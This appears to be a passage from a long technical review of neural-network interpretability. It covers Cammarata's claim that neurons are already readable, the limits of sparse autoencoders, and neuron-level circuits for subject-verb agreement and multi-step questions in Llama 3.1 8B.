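Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected both examples. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 study and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He presents the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

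Cammarata's main objection to the car example is that no later neuron takes the supposed combination as input. In the two-neuron example of superposition, feature C can be recovered because a later unit computes ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1). A car stored across dog neurons would likewise need a later neuron whose weights pick out that pattern. Without one, the pattern may exist, but the network doesn't use it to store a car. Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit the 2020 study showed and the only one he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another.

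According to a Chinese news report, Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it. They concluded that the dog neurons instead detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, whether dogs or cars. The signal then continues into later circuits for dogs and for cars. The optimization in feature visualization tended to settle on a dog because ImageNet contains far more dogs than cars.

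This explains, without assuming hidden storage, why a car detector would feed these neurons. It is harder to show that nothing in the network uses the combination, because the component that uses it could be several layers later or spread across neurons. Still, evidence for superposition should identify such a component, and the 2020 interpretation assumed that one exists.

Cammarata also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. According to Leiphone, his team constrained feature visualization to match how real photographs activate the network, which removed stray whiskers and fur. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all excited the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels had the opposite effect. The foxes and flames matter most here because the earlier check had failed to find them. Leiphone doesn't mention the cat legs, although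 a pair of legs can also form a V.

The round objects are weaker evidence. InceptionV1 uses ReLUs, which turn negative inputs into zero, so the next layer receives the same zero from the neuron for a ball as for anything else that leaves it inactive. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) raises this concern about interpreting images that produce large negative values. Such images help explain how a neuron computes its response, but the neuron doesn't pass on a signal for "round".

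### Better architectures and smaller networks

Cammarata's argument depends more on evidence from a whole network than on the two famous examples. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and says weak tools made the result look worse. He then used architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons became easily interpretable.

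The tools changed along with the architecture, so the two figures aren't a controlled comparison. The early estimate relied on older feature visualizations, and Leiphone reports that newer tools make even the original InceptionV1 much more readable. But the architecture must account for some of the difference, since Cammarata still gets messy deep layers when he retrains the original design. In a fair test, the same people would rate both networks with the same tools, without knowing which was which.

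*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 study that Cammarata co-wrote, had already provided evidence that late layers could be understood. It examined CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that learn from images and their captions. Most neurons in the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models seemed interpretable. Some responded to multiple ideas that people associate with each other, such as immigration and Mexico.

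Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that the smallest networks had neurons for coarser categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the smallest networks should instead have contained the most arbitrary mixtures.

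Leiphone describes a more drastic experiment that cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Information can't bypass this layer, so those ten neurons had to carry everything the later layers needed. All ten were interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for different angles, and two others covered several types of circle.

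That result counts against a simple version of superposition, in which any shortage of neurons makes them respond to mixtures of unrelated features. It counts less against the version that Elhage and colleagues tested, because only sparse features were stored in superposition in their toy networks. Curves and circles are common in photographs, so we might expect little superposition in an early visual layer anyway. Narrowing a later layer, which represents rarer objects, would be a harder test.

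Leiphone also reports that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, which Cammarata takes as a sign that the autoencoder itself can create the apparent entanglement. In other experiments on InceptionV1's early layers, however, sparse autoencoders found curve detectors that filled gaps between the existing neurons and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

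### Recursive generalization

As an alternative to superposition for explaining these mixed neurons, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new responses that develop from its existing ones. In his example, from a language model, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find a letter pair and a seemingly unrelated phrase, which are connected through "diy".

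The idea first appeared in a subsection of the 2021 CLIP study, but at the time Cammarata hadn't watched neurons develop during training. He has since done so, and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. Even the neurons that were hardest to interpret in a retrained InceptionV1 seemed to spread to neighbouring features.

Both explanations allow one neuron to respond to several things, but they make different predictions about which things it responds to and about the rest of the network.

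| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| What shares a neuron | Often unrelated features that rarely occur together | Features with a chain of connections between them |
| Effect of having fewer neurons | More unrelated features in each neuron | Broader categories in each neuron |
| What later layers contain | Neurons that separate the features again | No need for such neurons |
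| What happens during training | New features can go wherever they interfere least | New responses grow from existing ones |

The first prediction is difficult to test on a finished network, because almost any two things have some connection. Leiphone gives an example of a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and extends to other yellow things, then round things, then dogs in flower fields, and finally broccoli. A person could invent such a chain for a random pair of images. Records from training are better evidence, since they can show whether the neuron responded to the middle steps before the last one. A stronger test would use these records to predict what a neuron will respond to next.

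The two explanations can both be right. A network might extend a neuron to a related feature because that feature rarely occurs together with the neuron's original one, so the two interfere little. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision neurons that respond to unrelated groups such as poetry and dice. Records of how neurons like these changed during training would show whether an intermediate step connects the groups.

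Deleting the "iy" neuron to remove what the model knows about "do it yourself" also affects "iy" and "diy". Knowing that these responses came together through recursive generalization makes the damage easier to predict, but the neuron is still too large a unit for that edit.

### Testing the claim of interpretability

The 99–100% figure depends on who judges whether a neuron is interpretable and how broad a description they accept. The description "V shapes", for example, fits many photographs. Cammarata himself warns against relying on a single score for how clean a network is.

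In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for random directions also shared properties, so a person's ability to name what a neuron's top images have in common proves little. The figure would mean more alongside the same raters' score for random directions in the same layer. Network Dissection made that comparison with a fixed list of concepts. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes random-direction baselines, but for neurons in language models.

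For the V-shape neuron, the tests that Olah and colleagues used on curve detectors would be more convincing than another set of top images. If the neuron does detect V shapes, it should respond to simple drawings of a V, without fur or metal, and respond less to a cat's face when the pointed ears are hidden. Replacing it with a neuron whose weights were set by hand to detect V shapes should also have little effect on the network.

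Critics have mostly objected to how far Cammarata extends his conclusions. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the internals of the best models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the claim that most neurons are readable. Hilton's objection could hold even if every neuron were readable, because labeling them all wouldn't explain how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

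Image results also may not carry over to language, although Cammarata reports similar conclusions from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The last layer of an ImageNet classifier only has to help separate 1,000 categories, and one broader neuron can cover many similar ones, such as breeds of dog. A language model has to handle a vast number of rare names, facts and phrases. In the toy networks, rare features were the most likely to end up in superposition.

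## A one-layer language model and the turn to learned features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tried to interpret the neurons of a one-layer transformer, about the simplest language model that has neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The team then trained a second network to express the neurons' activations in terms of other units, called features, which were much easier to interpret. After this, much of the field studied learned features instead of neurons.

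The model has one attention block, one MLP block with 512 ReLU neurons, and a 128-dimensional residual stream. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text and code. In a model this shallow, MLP activations affect the token scores almost linearly, so researchers can calculate which tokens a unit makes more likely. The team also trained a second copy from different random starting weights to see whether the same features would appear.

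The researchers had first tried to train models whose neurons each respond to one feature, by allowing very few neurons to be active at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic because responding to several features can lower the loss, even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and each text contains one of four equally common features, each followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features.

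### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. Here the input x is the list of 512 neuron activations at one token. The encoder turns it into a longer list f of feature activations, and the decoder uses f to build an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is a direction in the space of neuron activations, and f_i is the strength of feature i. Apart from the constant b_d, the approximation is a weighted sum of directions, which researchers call a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of

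‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalizes errors in the approximation. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the feature activations, so the autoencoder tends to use few features for each token. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Every direction must have length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

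Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. They mainly studied the dictionary with 4,096 features, or eight per neuron. The training used no labels and no information about the model's output.

A few learned features still lined up with a single neuron. In Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, a single neuron explained about 4% of the features well, another 4% needed two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread across many. The kurtosis of the feature directions nevertheless showed that the neuron axes were privileged, which is consistent with the privileged-basis argument.

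### The rating and the causal checks

One learned feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron matches this feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons.

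The researchers had chosen this example because it was easy to test. To judge typical units, one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated 412 samples from 162 neurons and features without knowing which were which. The samples covered each unit's whole activation range, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at their strongest activations. He gave up to 14 points for his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the tokens that activate the unit and the tokens that the unit makes more likely.

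The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form even a hypothesis about it. The median feature sample scored 12. Other comparisons also favoured the learned features, but by smaller margins.

| Measure | Neurons | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Median human rating, out of 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Average accuracy of Claude at guessing, from a description, which tokens the unit promotes (chance is 50%) | 58% | 74% |
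| Median correlation with the most similar unit in the second copy of the model | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The gap in the human ratings is too large to dismiss, but the ratings come from one person, who was also an author. The team had excluded 460 of the 4,096 features because they never or almost never activated. Most of the rating points depended on what activates a unit, and only a few on what the unit contributes to the output. The study compared neurons with learned features rather than with random directions, so it doesn't show that neurons are no better than random directions.

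The researchers changed the features' values to see how this affected the model's output. Subtracting the Arabic feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding a feature at a high value made the model write text that matched the feature's interpretation. These results are stronger evidence than the descriptions that the model uses the features, because the autoencoder was trained without the model's output and could have found patterns that the model doesn't use.

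The researchers also replaced all the neuron activations with the autoencoder's approximation, and the model kept 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP block provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

The one-layer model is a special case because its 512 neurons have to handle all the text in the Pile, and no later layer can refine what they compute. Bricken and colleagues also warned that the nearly linear path to the output makes linear features more likely, so the results might not carry over to deeper models. They were somewhat reassured that other researchers had found interpretable features in models with several layers.

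### Evidence from larger models

Two other studies from 2023 examined the neurons of larger models directly. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

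The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. A more generous version of the score mixes a neuron's strongest examples with random text, so a guesser can do well just by telling the two apart. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, reports that a score of 0.718 on this version is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of neurons.

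That score of 0.718 was the average for directions in layer 10 that Bills and colleagues found by starting from random directions and adjusting them to be easier to explain. The average neuron in the layer scored 0.147. Explainable directions therefore exist away from the neuron axes, although the search selected them for being explainable.

A low score can also reflect a poor explanation, because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. High scores can mislead as well. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of them. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted its explanation. One neuron, explained as detecting days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" but not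 to "Thursday".

Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "2000 and 2001". The original scoring used five of the examples that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Since "2001" will almost never appear among the random examples, wrongly including it in the explanation is unlikely to lower the score.

They then tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers, using prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from a prompt about another year should change the answer. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. A neuron could still contribute a little, since many neurons could represent the year together. OpenAI had already pointed out that its explanations leave out downstream effects. A neuron that responds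 to full stops might help capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the same explanation would fit both.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from features instead of neurons. They labelled text for more than 100 properties, such as being in French or Python code, and trained classifiers to detect each property from the activations of at most k neurons. If a classifier works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the property, but if it needs more neurons, the property may be spread across them.

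Researchers studied neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many word combinations, such as "social security", through several neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single broad property, such as Python code. The researchers wouldn't call these neurons monosemantic outright, because no one can check a neuron against every possible feature.

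The two studies are compatible because Bills and colleagues tried to describe every neuron, while Gurnee and colleagues searched for the best neuron for each chosen property, and that search would find clean neurons even if they were rare. Neither result justified giving up on neurons in every layer, and the probing results gave a reason to treat early and middle layers separately.

### Larger dictionaries give different features

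The features Bricken and colleagues found depended on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096, there were three: one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. They called this feature splitting and conjectured that a large enough dictionary would approach an ideal set of "true features". Splitting needn't be a problem, since a user can choose how detailed a description to use.

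In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an ideal set emerges. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into simpler ones.

One test of completeness adds features from a larger dictionary for GPT-2 small to a smaller one. A feature that improves the approximation of the model's activations carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there. Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some features altogether, not just representing them more coarsely.

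Larger dictionaries have a different fault: the L1 penalty can favour features for combinations of properties over features for the properties themselves. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as two perpendicular directions of length one, and a blue square as their sum. An autoencoder with a feature for each must set both to 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature along the diagonal needs an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to represent every combination without error, but nine combined features give a lower penalty if the dictionary has room for them.

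Both dictionaries describe the same activations perfectly, so the decomposition isn't unique. The dictionary size and the penalty determine which one the autoencoder learns, so the result can't show whether the network itself treats colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in GPT-2. They trained another autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. In 73% of trials, GPT-4o-mini could pick the right feature out of five given only descriptions of its parts. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they may not capture everything in the Einstein feature.

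### Features that fail to activate

Combining features also makes some features unreliable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned feature in the language model Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It stayed off for "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate feature for "short" was active instead.

Since "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can build the "starts with S" direction into the feature for "short" and leave the general feature off. To confirm this, Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature, which sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. The ablation no longer had a significant effect if they removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction beforehand.

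They call this feature absorption and reproduced it in a toy example with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. When one feature occurred only together with another, more general one, the autoencoder's unit for the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity didn't remove it.

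A monitoring system might rely on a feature that seems to detect deceptive text. If absorption has occurred, the feature may miss particular kinds of deception even though every example that activates it looks right. Most feature descriptions are based only on the examples that activate the feature, so they won't reveal such gaps.

### Different runs and missing information

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Those with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty were more consistent than the newer TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero.

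*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reply to this objection. It estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

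The unstable features also lay within subspaces that reappeared from run to run. For example, two runs might produce the same plane but different axes within it, an ambiguity like that of the residual stream. In these regions, a subspace may be a better unit than any single learned feature.

The 79% figure means that the dictionary leaves 21% of the MLP block's contribution unexplained, and even 79% may be too favourable. Bricken and colleagues measured it against a model with the MLP block's activations set to zero, which may be an especially bad baseline. They also got similarly high percentages by training a new model with a small MLP. The baseline also affected the results of Leask and colleagues, whose smallest GPT-2 dictionary recovered 91.5% of the loss compared with setting the activations to zero, but 87.6% compared with replacing them with their average.

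Researchers who build circuits from learned features often add an error term for the part of the model's activations that the features don't capture. This preserves the model's behaviour but puts an uninterpreted vector into the explanation.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. A language model described the autoencoders' features and then used the descriptions to recognize the tokens that activated them. In many settings, especially in the larger Pythia models, its recognition scores were similar to those for trained models. The scores fell to about chance only when each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared.

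A likely explanation is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. The word "nature" produces a recognizable pattern wherever it appears, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for it, and the description "the word nature" easily scores well. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models usually responded to one token or a few. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but this didn't raise the usual scores.

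Heap and colleagues cite the 2023 Anthropic study as a case where automated scores separated trained from random models, but the results in its appendix are mixed. The random model had the higher median score for predicting activations, because it had more single-token features. The trained model scored higher only on the human rating and the test of output tokens, both of which take into account a feature's effect on the output.

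The random-network results therefore cast much more doubt on average description scores than on the causal checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends also running every method on a randomized network to see how much of a result appears there. Its title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper adds that random baselines can't show which explanation is right when several fit the trained network equally well.

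### What learned features are still good for

Many researchers who use sparse autoencoders no longer expect to find a single true list of features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Bricken and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2023 that it might not be meaningful to ask for the correct number of features.

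Dictionaries are still useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. For example, the autoencoder separated one base64 feature from the others, and the researchers worked out only afterward that it detected strings that encode ordinary text. Such a hypothesis can be tested on new text and by intervention, so it doesn't depend on the dictionary being unique or complete.

The case for learned features is weaker when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. In the first-letter task, no learned feature matched a simple linear classifier trained on labelled examples. In a comparison that Mueller and colleagues cite, labelled examples also produced better steering directions than learned features did. Their evidence on circuits favoured learned features over neurons. That advantage may depend on how the neurons are selected, since a later study of Llama 3.1 8B found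 neuron circuits about as sparse as those built from learned features. Researchers have also developed other learned units, including cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers.

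## Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, traced through neurons

Learned features once seemed to give much smaller circuits than neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on choosing the right verb form for a subject in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Fewer than 100 learned features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

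However, they used "neuron" to mean any coordinate of an activation vector. They compared learned features with coordinates of the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and no nonlinearity acts separately on any of these coordinates. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, this time including the neurons inside the MLP blocks. Their neuron circuits were about as small as those built from learned features.

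### The agreement task

The benchmark consists of pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Other templates are harder. "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", even though the nearest noun is plural. For each of four templates, Arora and colleagues chose a circuit using 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others.

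They measured performance by m, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. Let M be the full model and C the model with every unit outside the circuit set to its average. Let C̄ be the model with only the circuit set to its average, and ∅ the model with every unit set to its average. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

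A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points above "is", and the gap is 0 when every unit is set to its average value. If the circuit alone produces a gap of 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If a gap of 0.4 remains after ablating the circuit, its completeness is 0.1.

The researchers built separate circuits from neurons, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. They also built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the last three. They counted a unit separately at each token position, so a neuron that matters at both the subject and the last word counts twice.

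### Neurons in place of MLP outputs

Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients to choose the circuit's units, as Marks and colleagues had done. This method moves a unit's activation in ten steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other. It averages how strongly m responds to the activation across these steps, then multiplies that average by the total change in the activation to get the unit's score. The units with the highest scores form the circuit.

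With this method, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates that performed equally well, even though each layer of the model has more neurons (14,336) than output coordinates (4,096). Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B models showed the same pattern.

Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work better because they form a privileged basis and the MLP outputs don't. This could produce such a large difference because, through the down projection, each neuron adds to the residual stream in its own direction. That direction generally has a component along every output coordinate, so keeping one neuron's contribution intact can require thousands of coordinates. The scores fit this explanation, since they varied more across neurons than across MLP outputs and had more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for more of the total.

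### How RelP assigns credit

Learned features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but the remaining gap came from the method used to select units for the circuits. The most reliable way to measure a neuron's effect is to change its activation and run the model again, but doing this for each of Llama 3.1 8B's almost 460,000 neurons is very slow. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects at once, multiplying the change in each activation by the slope of m with respect to that activation. However, the slope describes only very small changes, and the model's nonlinearities can make the estimates inaccurate for larger ones.

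Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, reduce this problem by computing the slopes in a simplified version of the model. For Llama, the procedure works as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences, x and x′, and record the activation of each neuron v.
2. Freeze three quantities at their values on x: the number that each RMSNorm divides by, the attention weights of each head, and the factor σ(z) in the MLP's nonlinearity, z·σ(z). The output for x stays the same, but most of the operations are now linear.
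3. Work backwards from m to find its slope with respect to every neuron, which takes a single pass.
4. During this pass, halve the slope wherever a gated MLP multiplies two numbers that both depend on its input.
5. Multiply each neuron's slope by the difference in its activation between the sentences, and average the result over the training pairs:

RelP(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

The halving prevents double counting. Suppose the two numbers are 3 and 2, so their product is 6. The slope is 2 with respect to the first number and 3 with respect to the second. Multiplying each number by its slope gives 6 each time, for a total of 12, twice the actual product. Without the halving, the credit would double again at every gated MLP along the path.

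Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared these estimates with the effects they measured by swapping activations. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

In Llama 3.1 8B, RelP found circuits of about 200 neurons with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with learned features. It also did better than integrated gradients when the researchers chose neurons using single sentences without their counterparts. They tested all the circuits in the original model, so RelP's simplifications could affect which neurons they chose but not the circuits' scores.

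RelP alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also applied it to the 2024 comparison in Pythia-70M and still needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of the performance, whereas about 100 learned features explained most of it. They followed the earlier setup, so their "neurons" were presumably the same coordinates as before. Pythia-70M is also much smaller than Llama, which may account for some of the difference.

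### What the 200 neurons leave out

The 200 neurons' nearly perfect faithfulness on this task shows that they account for the choice between "is" and "are", but the model may need other neurons to produce a verb at all. The ablation could miss those neurons because it uses averages from other agreement sentences, which preserve whatever those sentences share, such as the fact that a verb should come next.

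The circuit also leaves out how attention heads move information about the subject to the verb's position. The neuron ablations leave the attention blocks running. RelP also freezes the attention weights, so a neuron's attribution score excludes its effect on where a head attends.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) included this step in its study of Pythia-1B. The circuit has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head in layer 13, and eight neurons at the position before the verb. The neurons at the subject are much more active for plural subjects than for singular ones. The head carries this information forward, and the neurons before the verb adjust the scores of the verb forms, although some of them push towards the wrong form.

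Setting this circuit's activations to their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with those from the sentence with the opposite number moved the model 83% of the way to the opposite preference. The same two interventions on the head and all the neurons at those layers and positions gave 83% and 88%, but involved about 6,000 times as many neurons. The circuit did almost as well on 80 sentences based on Wikipedia text, with 73% and 82%.

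Within the head, nearly all of the effect passed through one direction in its 256-dimensional value output. The researchers found this direction by training on labelled pairs. A search for a single coordinate would have been less promising, because the axes of a head's value vectors are arbitrary.

They built the circuit partly by hand. They added some neurons they had found with another method, removed three that made little difference, and left out the first MLP block because ablating it damages the model too broadly. They claim only that the circuit is the main route for the information, since a second head also carries some of it.

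Pythia-1B had learned agreement by training step 2,000 of 143,000, but it later relied on fewer neurons and a different head for it. A list of the important neurons may therefore become outdated if training continues, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues also tried a question that needs an intermediate step: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had previously traced how another model answers it, using learned features that span layers. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues used RelP to find 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They read automatically written descriptions of these neurons, picked 23 that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them by hand into six groups like those in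 the earlier work.

| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | One for English, one for several languages, one for Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | One for statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | One mainly for Houston, one for various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | All four mention the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | One for words ending in "un" |

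The researchers tested each group of neurons by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's supposed role. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

The researchers could choose the multiplier for each group, so it isn't very surprising that they could change the answer. Strong changes to other influential neurons might also have changed it. The new answer is better evidence, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to replace Austin with another state's capital. The "state" group failed, which shows that a group with a sensible description and a high score may not have the expected effect.

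They then tested one "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on 50 questions of this kind. In most cases, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state by scaling the neuron's activation to between zero and twice its normal value. This suggests that the model had computed the state and that the neuron affects the step from the state to its capital. Results from testing one neuron on many questions are also less likely to depend on a lucky choice than results from testing six groups on one question.

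In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found no evidence that neurons with highly rated explanations carried the concepts described. They had chosen neurons by how well the explanations predicted the neurons' activity, whereas Arora and colleagues started from the neurons' estimated effect on the answer. Descriptions may be more useful for interpreting neurons already known to affect the answer than for finding them.

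Arithmetic gave similar results. On 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99, the researchers looked for neurons whose RelP scores could distinguish sums ending in a particular digit. They found at least one neuron that did this well for each of the ten digits, and another that tracked whether the sum was odd or even. Other researchers had found such neurons before, but this study placed them in the circuit that produces the answer.

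The researchers excluded 12 neurons by hand from these case studies, but not from the agreement benchmark. These neurons had appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions, and seemed to carry no task-specific information. Leaving them out makes sense if the goal is to find what distinguishes one question from another. But the model may still need them, so the remaining circuit isn't a full account of how it answers.

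### Small circuits and readable ones

A circuit can be small even if its neurons are polysemantic, because a narrow task may involve only one of each neuron's meanings. In the agreement circuit, neuron 12056 in layer 19 becomes strongly negative for plural subjects in English and positive for what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. An English benchmark doesn't measure how removing this neuron affects the other two languages. The circuit's small size is therefore compatible with the unreadable neurons that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model.

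The automatic descriptions don't always help either. One of the highest-scoring neurons at the subject has a description about production processes in chemistry. When Arora and colleagues examined some of the most important neurons by hand, they found clearer patterns. One neuron, for example, responds to plural nouns in several languages.

The connections add to the difficulty. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same four researchers, groups the neurons and describes the groups automatically. Some of these groups affected the model's output as expected, but the circuit is easier to read because its units are now groups rather than single neurons.

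Readability matters for editing a network. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then looked through the learned features in the classifier's circuit, and the researchers ablated those that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, accuracy at identifying professions rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54%. The best comparable result from ablating neurons was 75.5% for profession and 73.2% for gender. These neurons were again coordinates in the broad sense, so the experiment is worth repeating with neurons from inside the MLP blocks.

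### Other comparisons of neurons and learned features

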